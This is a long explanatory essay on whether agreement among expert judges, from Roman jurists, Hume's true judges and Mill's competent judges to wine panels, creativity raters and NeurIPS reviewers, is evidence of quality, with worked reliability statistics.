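# Whether consensus among expert judges reliably tracks quality

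## What it means for a panel's verdict to track quality

An expert panel is a group of informed judges who assess the same items and whose separate opinions are combined into a single result. Wine competitions use panels to award medals, funding agencies to choose grants, and scientific conferences to accept papers. Medical researchers and AI developers use them to label the cases they test their instruments and models on. People usually take the result as good evidence about the wine, the grant or the diagnosis. Whether they are right depends on what the result has to match and how anyone could tell that it does.

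Suppose a foundation offers scholarships for the best essays by school leavers. Five experienced teachers read all sixty entries and mark each out of 20, without seeing one another's marks. Each teacher is a judge, the five together are the panel, and the single result the foundation takes from their marks is the verdict. An essay needs 14 to reach the shortlist. Essay 17 gets 15, 14, 14, 13 and 9.

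A teacher who gave essay 17 a 15 may give it an 11 if it reappears in the pile two weeks later. A judge's self-consistency is the extent to which they give the same item the same score on a second occasion, while agreement is the extent to which different judges give the same item the same score. Agreement on essay 17 is poor. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call both kinds of variation "noise", whether two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses or one doctor decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon.

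The foundation, though, is paying for better essays to get higher marks. The validity of a score or verdict is how closely it follows the quality that people use it to measure. If all five teachers rewarded neat handwriting without noticing, they could mark the whole batch twice, give almost the same marks both times, agree closely with one another and still shortlist the wrong pupils. Handwriting is the standard example of an irrelevant influence on essay judges in *Validity*, the opening chapter of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and test specialists publish jointly. A mistake that several judges have in common is a shared error, and averaging their marks does not remove it.

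Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* makes a similar point with a bathroom scale. The scale may give the same reading every time and still be off by five pounds. It also doesn't measure height, even though tall people tend to weigh more. Similarly, a teacher who rewards long essays may grade consistently without measuring quality, even if longer essays tend to be better.

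To find out whether the marks are valid, the foundation needs a criterion, a measure of the quality that does not depend on the panel's verdict. A mark from a sixth teacher who has seen the other marks would not qualify. The pupils' university results might, though they would leave out much of what the foundation hopes for. Psychologists who study hiring call this difficulty the criterion problem, and the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) calls it the most fundamental problem in checking tests against outcomes. In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike wrote of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of a selection, and anything a foundation can collect is a stand-in for that goal.

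For a panel's verdict to track quality, it must do more than correlate with it. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Suppose teachers mark essays by the school crest on the paper, giving higher marks to more famous schools. If the best writers happen to attend the most famous school, marks will correlate with quality. But a pupil who turned a weak essay into a strong one on the same paper would get the same mark, and a fine writer from an obscure school would get a low one.

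Specialists still disagree about how to define validity, and Bandalos (2018) reports in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition satisfies every party. The chapter *Validity* ties the term to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". That caution is useful here whichever side is right, because marks that identify good prose may be poor at identifying future engineers.

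### From five marks to one verdict

The foundation still has to turn 15, 14, 14, 13 and 9 into a decision. If it takes a majority vote, each mark counts as a yes or a no, and essay 17 goes through by three to two. If it takes the average, the essay gets 13 and misses the shortlist. Voting discards the strength of each opinion, so the 9 counts the same as the 13. Because averaging keeps that information, one harsh or careless marker can keep an essay off the shortlist even when most of the panel would pass it.

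Majority rules differ in how they treat split votes. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labeled each patient's infection as bacterial or viral without seeing one another's labels, and a label was accepted if at least two chose it. One of the rules in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026), which concerns involuntary movements in children, is stricter. A symptom counts as present if at least three of five clinicians mark it and as absent only if none does, and cases with one or two votes are dropped. This leaves cleaner labels, but any accuracy figure based on them applies only to the clear cases.

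The teachers could also talk until they agree. The one who gave 9 might point out that essay 17 never answers the question set, and her colleagues might lower their marks. She might instead discover that she had missed a page and raise her mark, or give way because it is late and the chair wants to finish. The verdict would be unanimous in each case, and an outsider could not tell which had happened. Some panels take precautions, as in the procedure of *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, where three experts first assess each case alone and then meet under a facilitator who makes sure that everyone speaks. Even so, agreement after a meeting is partly a result of the meeting, so it does not amount to several separate judgments.

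An adjudicator can decide when discussion fails or would take too long. *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* tests software that looks for problems with dental braces. If at least two of the three experts gave the same answer, that became the panel's answer; if all three differed, they discussed the case. An outside expert, who could see both answers, then adjudicated the cases where the panel and the software disagreed. This can catch some of the panel's mistakes, but not when the software made the same mistake, because the outside expert reviewed only disagreements.

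### When someone can check, and when no one can

Some of what the five teachers assess can be checked today. If an essay dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1658, a reference book will show that the date is ten years late. Many questions about AI systems can also be checked. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates features of a system's records that a program can verify, such as whether a call to an outside tool succeeded, from subjective features, which need several human raters because raters often disagree about them. Where verified answers exist, a panel's verdict tracks quality if the panel gets the verified cases right and its record on them is a fair guide to similar cases that nobody has checked. A judge's competence is the probability that the judge is right on a given kind of question.

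Verified answers are scarcer than they look, though. According to Unofficial Google Data Science, golden data, the answers data scientists treat as correct, often comes from experts, who make mistakes. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) describes how medical researchers similarly rely on a "panel diagnosis" when no single error-free test for a disease exists. A new test that matches such a diagnosis agrees with the panel, but the panel may be wrong.

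Other verdicts can only be checked later. A funding agency scores proposals this year and learns over the next ten years what the research produced. Here a verdict tracks quality if proposals with higher scores tend to turn out better. This need only hold on average, because chance affects how any single proposal turns out. It is hard to check because the agency rarely learns what the rejected applicants would have done with the money, and the funding itself helps the winners succeed.

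A standard that includes later follow-up can still depend on expert judgment. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* deals with fainting, for which no independent standard exists. The researchers waited a year, then counted a diagnosis as correct if the first physician, a research physician and the follow-up all agreed with enough certainty. They sent the remaining cases to a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist. The follow-up added new information about each patient, but the original diagnosis was still part of the standard the researchers used to judge it.

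For qualities like originality or beauty, evidence that the panel judged well has to be indirect. A search can show whether someone has already made essay 17's argument, but neither a search nor the author's later career will show whether the thought is fresh in the sense the foundation cares about. One test is whether the judges respond to the argument or to the name at the top of the page. Another is whether a separately chosen panel ranks the essays in a similar order. Agreement between panels is weaker evidence than a check against a fact, since two panels of teachers with the same training may simply share a taste.

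A judgment can be right or wrong even when no one can check it. A wine that someone drank two centuries ago was sweet or dry, although no one can now find out which. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom and his colleagues, makes this distinction by arguing that validity is to validation as truth is to verification. The lack of a criterion limits what people can learn about a panel, but it doesn't settle whether the quality exists apart from the panel's opinion.

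An essay can raise all of these difficulties when a panel judges the accuracy of its dates, its author's promise and the originality of its ideas. One mark out of 20 combines the three judgments. Even if the panel proves reliable on the dates, that does not show it is reliable on the other two.

### Evidence of quality, or what quality consists in

In *Calling Balls and Strikes*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) retells an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The same disagreement arises over panels of judges. Someone who says that the judges' consensus is evidence of quality allows that the judges might be wrong, while someone who says that quality consists in the consensus does not.

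Even if the essay the teachers favoured were always the best one, that would not settle whether they favoured it because it was best or it was best because they favoured it. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts, but disagree about whether the gods love the acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a dispute over the "order of determination", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains.

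Part of the confusion comes from the authority that panels hold. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game whose players used to keep the score themselves and now appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule has not changed. The scorer has a duty to apply it, and one who is drunk or careless can get it wrong. Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only rule is that the scorer decides, so the rulings cannot be mistaken. When a foundation declares its panel's decision final, the panel's choice wins even if another essay is better.

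Hart adds that if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players accept it, they are now playing a different game, scorer's discretion. Well-intentioned panels can move in the same direction. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which expert raters label the responses of AI models so that developers can calibrate LLM judges, large language models that score other models' work. A senior expert settles disputed items, and where raters keep disagreeing about a standard, the developers revise it. This is an improvement if the wording was vague, but it may also shift the definition of a good response towards whatever raters find easy to agree on. Higher agreement would then be weak evidence about the quality the developers set out to measure.

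Few prize-givers would accept what follows from strictly equating quality with the panel's verdict. Borsboom and colleagues work out the consequences of the same view for psychological tests. If intelligence is simply a person's expected score on a given test, then every test is valid by definition, and each measures a different intelligence. By the same reasoning, two panels that ranked the sixty essays in opposite orders would not be contradicting each other, and replacing one teacher would slightly change what "quality" means.

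A more careful version of this view, which is harder to dismiss, counts only the judgments of suitable judges in good conditions. On Wright's account, whether a thing is red depends only on the judgments of attentive observers with normal sight, in good light. An observer at dusk can therefore be wrong about a colour even though colour depends on observers. Beauty may be like this. David Hume and John Stuart Mill each rested a standard of value on the verdict of suitably qualified judges. If they were right, the judgment of good judges at their best settles the matter, but the verdict of five tired teachers is still only evidence of what that judgment would be. Tallarita takes a comparable position on umpires, holding that calling a strike takes interpretation but that there are still good and bad calls, which the rules and shared practices of the game help to tell apart.

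### From the essay to next year's essays

If a panel can be wrong, Essay 17 has a quality that doesn't depend on the panel's verdict, and error can enter at several points between the two. A teacher first reads the essay and forms an impression. She may miss a clever argument from outside her subject, or her impression may be less accurate because the essay is her fifty-eighth that week. She then turns the impression into a mark. Two teachers with the same impression can give different marks, since one may consider 14 respectable and the other outstanding, and a teacher who recognises her own pupil's style may write down a mark she does not believe. Finally, the foundation combines the marks, which reduces error if the teachers err in different directions, but much less if they err in the same direction.

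Once the foundation publishes its shortlist, candidates study the winning essays and schools coach their pupils in whatever seems to have won. The chapter *Validity* gives a similar example, in which teachers may concentrate on the subjects that official tests cover and neglect the others. Some of this improves the essays, and some only makes them resemble past winners. Optimisation pressure is effort or selection aimed at raising the verdict, whether or not quality rises with it. Over the same years, the five teachers on the panel may also change their idea of a good essay. This change is called drift. But even if they keep the same standards and mark with the same care, they will be reading essays by candidates who have learned what they like.

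## Standards defined by the verdict of qualified judges

In 426 two Roman emperors made the majority opinion of legal writers final, as a foundation can do with its panel's decision. David Hume and John Stuart Mill later gave qualified judges a larger role. For Hume their verdict settles what is beautiful, and for Mill it settles which pleasure is better. Some psychologists now define something as creative if suitable observers agree that it is.

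### The Law of Citations

Roman courts relied on the writings of jurists, legal specialists who had published opinions over several centuries. The jurists often contradicted one another, so an advocate could usually find a respected jurist who supported his side. On 7 November 426 the emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III sent the Senate of Rome an order, which historians call the Law of Citations, to settle whom the courts should follow. The order, which Bassano prints in French translation in *Introduction historique au droit*, gave full authority to five jurists: Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Gaius and Modestinus. Advocates could also cite writers whom these five had quoted, if a comparison of manuscripts confirmed the passage.

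When the jurists disagreed, the court had to follow the majority. If they were evenly split, it had to follow the side that included Papinian. For example, if Papinian and Gaius took one view, Paul and Ulpian took the other, and Modestinus had written nothing on the point, the court had to follow Papinian and Gaius. If Modestinus had sided with Paul and Ulpian, the court had to follow those three instead. The court used its own judgment only when the jurists were evenly split and Papinian had given no opinion.

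The five names are a strange list of the best legal minds. Pugsley (2017), in *From the Law of Citations to Justinian's Digest*, points out that Gaius and Modestinus did not match Papinian, while Julian, the greatest jurist of his age, was only in the second rank. He suggests that an earlier version of the law covered just Papinian and the jurists Papinian had quoted. Paul, Ulpian and Modestinus came after Papinian, and nobody quoted Gaius, so the drafters could add these four only by naming them. If this conjecture is right, four of the five were named because Papinian had not quoted them, and their record of being right mattered little.

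The emperors also declared Paul and Ulpian's notes on Papinian's works worthless. Pugsley points out the odd consequence that the success of an objection to Papinian could depend on where Paul and Ulpian had written it. If they disagreed with him in those notes, his view stood, but if they made the same objection in their own books, they outvoted him two to one, leaving aside the other two jurists.

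Pugsley also thinks that scribes had less reason to copy a passage in which Paul was outnumbered, because lawyers could no longer win a case with it. Nobody knows how the courts applied the law. But if minority opinions did drop out of the manuscripts, later lawyers lost the arguments they would have needed to see where the majority was wrong.

A century later the emperor Justinian rejected the method. In 530 he ordered his minister Tribonian to compile the jurists' writings into a single work, the Digest. In *The Digest or Pandects*, Justinian told him not to judge which view was best by the number of authors who held it, since one lesser author might be right on some point against many greater ones. He ranked no jurist above the others, reasoning that each carried more weight on some subjects than on others. In modern terms, competence varies with the question, so a fixed tie-breaker will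 sometimes favor the wrong person. He also told Tribonian to use the notes on Papinian wherever they were needed.

Justinian's method required someone to read the arguments and choose between them, which the Law of Citations had spared the courts from doing. He then gave the chosen passages the force of law on his own authority. Neither emperor had to show that his procedure found the best rule, because a legislator can make a mistaken opinion binding. Defending the majority as a guide to the right answer would have required explaining why three jurists should be right more often than two. The Marquis de Condorcet did not offer a mathematical argument for that until 1785.

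### Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty exists in the mind of the person who feels it, and because a feeling does not refer to anything outside itself, no feeling can be mistaken. The second is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton seems as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife. Hume reconciles them by arguing that some people are in a better condition than others to feel what a work is suited to make people feel.

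Hume gives the true judge five traits. Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities when they are mixed with others. Practice means experience of the art and going over the same work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. A judge needs comparison because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them. Freedom from prejudice means setting aside any friendship or quarrel with the author and taking up the position of the audience the work was made for. Good sense lets the judge see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose. Few people have all five traits, and Hume takes the "joint verdict" of those who do as the true standard of taste.

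Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key is a criterion for judging the tasters, whereas a vote among the people present would have gone against the only two who had noticed anything. But the find proves only that there was iron and leather in the cask, not that the wine was otherwise good. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, adds that each man missed what the other had tasted, so both verdicts were partly wrong.

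Hume names no judge whose opinion breaks ties, as Papinian's did among Roman jurists. When people disagree about a work, he expects that someone lacks one of the five traits he requires of a good judge, and that person's opinion counts for less. But he allows that some differences are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without any loss of judgment, and no standard can settle such differences.

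That exception may explain why the verdict has to be joint. Suppose two friends disagree about a play and a true judge sides with one of them. On Shelley's reading, the other friend can still say that the difference is one of temperament. That excuse gets harder to believe as more true judges agree with the first. Unlike a majority vote, their agreement serves to indicate that the question has an answer at all.

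Shelley concludes that true judges are ideal figures who are never wrong. He is answering the philosopher Jeffrey Wieand, who takes them to be real people who can make mistakes, and so looks for the standard in general rules of art instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, scholars still disagree about whether true judges could ever differ. If true judges are ideal, every actual jury is in the same position as the five tired teachers. Real judges can be convened, but if they can all be wrong together, something other than their verdict must make it wrong.

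### The charge of circularity

Hume asked how anyone could tell true judges from pretenders. His critics say he has no answer, because on his account good works are those that good judges approve, and good judges are those who approve good works. Windsor (2023) goes through the main replies in *Not Circular*.

Wieand argues that the circularity affects only what people can know. True judges might settle what is beautiful even if no one could identify them. Windsor objects that the standard would then be useless, and that there would be no reason to believe it exists.

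Most later discussions start from Peter Kivy's statement of the problem. Kivy tried to show that most of the traits can be established without deciding which works are good. This is easiest to accept for good sense and freedom from prejudice, since one can find out whether a critic reasons well about other things or is married to the painter. Windsor argues that practice and comparison, which look harder to establish, require only a large and varied acquaintance with works, including bad ones. Delicacy is the hardest to establish. Kivy proposed to recognise it by a person's general emotional sensitivity, but someone who feels every success and disappointment in life deeply may still miss what is in a painting.

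Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. Some works have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, as Homer pleased both ancient Athens and the London of Hume's day. People can study these works to form general rules about which features please and which displease when they are strong and easy to notice. They can then test a critic by seeing whether she detects the same features where they are faint. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, a disciple's receding hand is too large, and a viewer who notices this shows more delicacy than one who does not. Once enough of these tests have identified the true judges, their joint verdict provides a ranking of new works, which the rules alone cannot provide. Because the argument starts from long and general approval, it does not assume in advance who the true judges are.

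Whether it succeeds depends on how works win that approval. Hume writes that people of delicate taste gain influence over others, that many can enjoy a fine stroke only after someone points it out, and that each convert wins over others. Shelley takes this to mean that true judges start the process by which a work becomes a classic. If so, anyone who checks today's critics against the classics is partly checking them against earlier critics. Windsor answers that critics have no privileged role in preserving masterpieces, because a masterpiece needs everyone's consent. That shows critics cannot make a classic by themselves, but not that the rest of the public would have consented without them.

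The test of time is also slow, and its results sometimes change. Windsor concedes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Anyone who had used the test in 1800 to identify good judges of painting might have rated his admirers lower.

Even if the circle can be broken, someone has to explain why these five traits make a person a better judge of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent interpreters tend to see this regress, rather than the circle, as the main problem. Calling someone's sense "good" already expresses approval of it. Hume replies that all mankind values such a character, but Windsor finds plausible exceptions. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to reason well, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without prolonged study. Organizers who choose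 competition judges for their years of experience are assuming that experience improves judgment of the particular thing being judged, and they would have to check whether it does.

### Mill's competent judges

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill defends the view that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the measure of right action. Opponents called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who have experienced two pleasures can say which is better.

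Mill requires only that the judges have experienced both pleasures. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel a moral duty to, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is higher in quality. Where the judges differ, Mill accepts the majority's decision as final. He sees no alternative, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is worse.

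Mill first requires near-unanimity among judges who would not give up one pleasure for any amount of the other, but then accepts a simple majority. Near-unanimity of that kind would be striking evidence of some important difference between the pleasures. A vote of 51 to 49 would show only that slightly more of the judges lean one way, and Mill does not explain why such a narrow majority should establish a difference in kind.

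Experience can also change what a person is able to enjoy. A woman who spends ten years learning to appreciate string quartets may come to find the pop songs of her youth dull. She has known both pleasures, but she is comparing the quartets with a memory, or with songs she can no longer enjoy as she did. The test also excludes people who tried quartets and gave up, because they never became well acquainted with them, so the judges are mostly people who liked what they heard.

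Mill considered the opposite case, in which people who once enjoyed poetry end up preferring drink. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies of neglect, and concluded that these people can no longer enjoy the higher pleasure. He doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both pleasures had ever calmly chosen the lower. Applied evenly, the requirement of equal susceptibility also disqualifies the woman with the quartets. It also brings back Hume's difficulty, because it is hard to tell whether someone is still susceptible to poetry without seeing whether she chooses it.

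A preference for one pleasure also doesn't have to be a judgment of its quality. Mill says people's unwillingness to sink to a lower kind of life might come from pride or love of liberty, though he thinks "a sense of dignity" is the best name for it. Someone who turns down a drunken evening as undignified has expressed a view about the person she wants to be, but she may still think the evening would have been more pleasant. Other preferences depend on circumstances, as when someone who has read poetry all week wants a good dinner.

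Mill is easier to defend if "final" means that the verdict cannot be appealed, as it does for Hart's official scorer. The experienced majority is then the best evidence available about which pleasure is better, though it can still be wrong. But its authority would then depend on how the judges formed their preferences, and Mill's single qualification, that they be acquainted with both pleasures, does little to control that.

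### General acceptance in American courts

In 1923 an American court made agreement within a profession the condition for admitting scientific evidence at trial. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify about a lie-detector test based on changes in his blood pressure. The trial court refused, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in *Frye v. United States*. It held that the principle behind such testimony must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that the blood-pressure test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

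Under *Frye*, the qualified judges are all the specialists in a field. The court did not require a count of them or say how many must accept a method. If they are seriously divided, the method is not generally accepted and the evidence is excluded. This spares judges and jurors from settling scientific disputes for which they have no training, but it also excludes sound methods that are still new. The result also depends on how the court defines the field. A court that asks only professional lie-detector examiners about lie detection will probably find more acceptance than one that asks research psychologists, because people who reject a technique seldom choose to use it for a living.

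The Supreme Court ended the *Frye* test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and said that none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on laboratory and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new analyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded this testimony, partly because the new analyses had not been published or peer reviewed.

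The justices relied mainly on the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975. The rule on expert witnesses did not mention general acceptance, and the Court thought so rigid a requirement was at odds with the rules' permissive approach. It told trial judges to examine the method themselves and ask whether it can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it gives wrong results, and whether standards control its use. General acceptance remained one consideration among several.

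Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, noted that scientists distinguish a method's validity from its reliability, meaning the consistency of its results, and that courts had to be concerned with validity. A method's error rate bears directly on its validity, but a profession can accept a method whose error rate nobody has measured. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that weighing these considerations would require judges to become amateur scientists. In 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and again excluded the families' experts. New York and some other states kept general acceptance as the test in their own courts.

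### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity cannot calculate an error rate for judges, because an original poem has no correct rating. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with its field, independently agree that it is.

Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique begins with an open-ended task that does not depend much on special skill. Participants might all make a collage from the same set of coloured paper, or write a short poem. Judges with experience in the field then rate all the products separately and in different random orders. The researchers do not train them or tell them what "creative" means. The judges compare the products with one another rather than with the best work in the field. They also rate qualities such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal,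 so that the researchers can check whether they are treating "creative" as a synonym for "well made". If the judges agree closely enough, each product's creativity score is the average of its creativity ratings.

Studies that use the technique commonly report reliability coefficients between about 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures describe the panel's average. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges and *k* is the number of judges, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

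R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten judges and a correlation of only 0.3 between any two of them, R is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. A second panel of ten similar judges would produce a similar ranking, even though any two members of the first panel might disagree about many of the products.

Amabile argued that when creativity is defined by the verdict of qualified judges, high agreement among them establishes validity as well as reliability. Critics reply that the technique shows only reliability and that its validity comes from the definition, just as any intelligence test would be valid if intelligence were defined as the score on it. Under this definition, ten art teachers who all preferred crowded collages could not be wrong about which collages were most creative.

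Much depends on who counts as an "appropriate" judge, as it does on who counts as a "true" judge in Hume. Maud Hickey tested the technique on children's musical compositions in 2001, with several groups of judges. The reliability of the ratings was 0.73 among music theorists, 0.64 among music teachers, and 0.04 among professional composers, who might seem the obvious experts. Hickey suggested that teachers may be the best judges of children's music. That may be true, since teachers hear far more of it than composers do. But if a researcher chooses judges because they agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that they were the right judges. Changing the panel can also change the scores. When James Kaufman and his colleagues had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate the same 205 poems in 2008, the two groups' ratings were quite different.

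Defenders answer that every measure of creativity ultimately depends on somebody's judgment, and that prize juries and editors already decide which work counts as creative by judging it. They add that Amabile also described what the judges are supposed to recognise, a response that is both novel and appropriate to an open-ended task. The ratings can therefore be checked against predictions about when people will be more or less creative. In one of her experiments, as she had predicted, judges rated collages by girls competing for prizes as less creative than collages by girls who expected the prizes to be raffled.

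This is better support than agreement alone, because the prediction could have failed. But anyone who relies on it is treating the judges' agreement as a measurement of creativity that might be wrong, not as its definition. The experiment also doesn't rule out that competition made the girls tidier and more cautious, and that the judges simply liked loose, crowded collages.

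## How closely experts agree, and what agreement can prove

Researchers who use panels often publish reliability figures, like those for Maud Hickey's judges of children's music, and take a high figure as a sign that the judging worked. A high figure does show that the judges had something in common, but that might be an ear for good music or a preference they all picked up in the same classes.

### Measuring agreement

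The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees that worked separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

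| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%, but they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Committee 1 accepted 26% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 27%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have accepted the same paper about 7% of the time and rejected the same paper about 54% of the time.

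Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two committees' agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect.

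Percent agreement is most misleading when one answer is rare. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Reviewers on one side of the experiment flagged 23 papers for an ethics check and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The two sides still agreed on 96% of papers, because neither flagged most of them, but kappa is only about 0.11.

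Cohen's kappa is for two judges who sort items into categories. Many panels have more than two members, and some members miss some items. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, can cope with both. It compares the disagreement in the data, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the same scores at random among the items, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

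Whoever uses alpha decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. Mismatches between categories usually all count the same, while differences between marks out of 20 are usually squared, so a 15 against a 9 counts 36 times as much as a 15 against a 14. For the 2014 NeurIPS decisions, alpha is 0.33, the same as kappa.

For numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the items. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part common to everyone who read the paper, an offset for reviewers who are generally harsh or lenient, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The intraclass correlation is 1.28 / 2.79, or 0.46. After they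 subtracted the offsets, it rose to 1.28 / 2.55, or 0.50.

An intraclass correlation depends on both the judges and how much the work varies in quality. Suppose an editor had thrown out the weakest papers before review, so that the common variance fell by half to 0.64. The correlation would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.34, even if every reviewer had read just as carefully. A competition that attracts only decent entries will tend to have lower agreement than one that attracts entries of every quality, so comparing the two figures would be unfair to the first competition's judges.

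### Equal agreement, unequal validity

The Spearman–Brown formula, which gave the reliability of Amabile's creativity panels, calculates how reliable the average of several judges' scores is. Let *C* be the variance that the judges' scores have in common and *P* the variance private to each judge. Two judges then correlate at *r* = *C* / (*C* + *P*). Averaging *k* judges leaves *C* unchanged but cuts *P* to *P*/*k*, because private errors partly cancel. The formula therefore gives the average a reliability of *C* / (*C* + *P*/*k*), whether or not *C* reflects quality.

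Suppose nine teachers mark a large pile of handwritten essays. Each mark is the sum of three unrelated parts: the essay's quality (variance 1), a bias towards neat handwriting that all nine teachers share (variance 1), and noise private to each teacher (variance 2). Any two teachers' marks share 2 of their 4 units of variance, so they correlate at 0.50. The reliability of the nine teachers' average is 4.5 / 5, or 0.90, which most researchers would consider high enough to publish.

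The average has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2/9, or 2.22. Quality accounts for only 1 of that, so the average correlates with quality at 1 / √2.22, or 0.67.

If the teachers had ignored handwriting and the common part of their scores had been entirely quality, any two teachers' scores would still have correlated at 0.50, and the average would still have had a reliability of 0.90. But the average would have correlated with quality at √0.90, or 0.95.

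A researcher with only the marks could not tell these two panels apart. A different agreement statistic would not help her, because the common and private variances are the same in both cases. She would need other evidence, such as the pupils' later results, or she could have the essays typed and see whether the ranking changed.

In Cortes and Lawrence's model, a NeurIPS paper's "objective quality" is the part of its scores that reviewers share, so a general fondness for some fashionable method would count as objective quality too. They acknowledge the problem, writing that if both committees picked papers by the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but not correct.

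Low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement because it limits how closely a panel's average rating can track quality. The correlation between the two cannot exceed the square root of the average's reliability, because the rest of its variance is noise. The professional composers in Hickey's study had a reliability of only 0.04, so their average rating of the children's compositions could have measured quality only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.20, however quality is defined.

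### Wine judges and blind repeats

Testing judges against themselves rules out a common explanation for their disagreements, that they like different things. Differences in taste between people can't explain why one person gives the same wine different scores an hour apart.

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a winery, persuaded the California State Fair to let him run such a test. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers four years of these tests, with 65 to 70 judges a year. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave it anything from a Bronze to a Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Hodgson also analysed the scores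 panel by panel and concluded that only about half the panels had made awards based solely on the wine.

Keeping three scores within one medal group is a demanding standard, which a judge can miss by a single point. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) uses a more lenient one. In four tastings with hidden repeats, about a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds came within two ranks. They were more consistent than chance would predict. This suggests that wine judges do perceive something about the wine, but that a single score records it only roughly.

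Competitions also disagree with one another. Hodgson (2009) looked at more than 4,000 wines in 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that were entered in more than three, 47% won at least one Gold, but 84% of those Gold winners received no award at another competition. Winning Gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win Gold at another.

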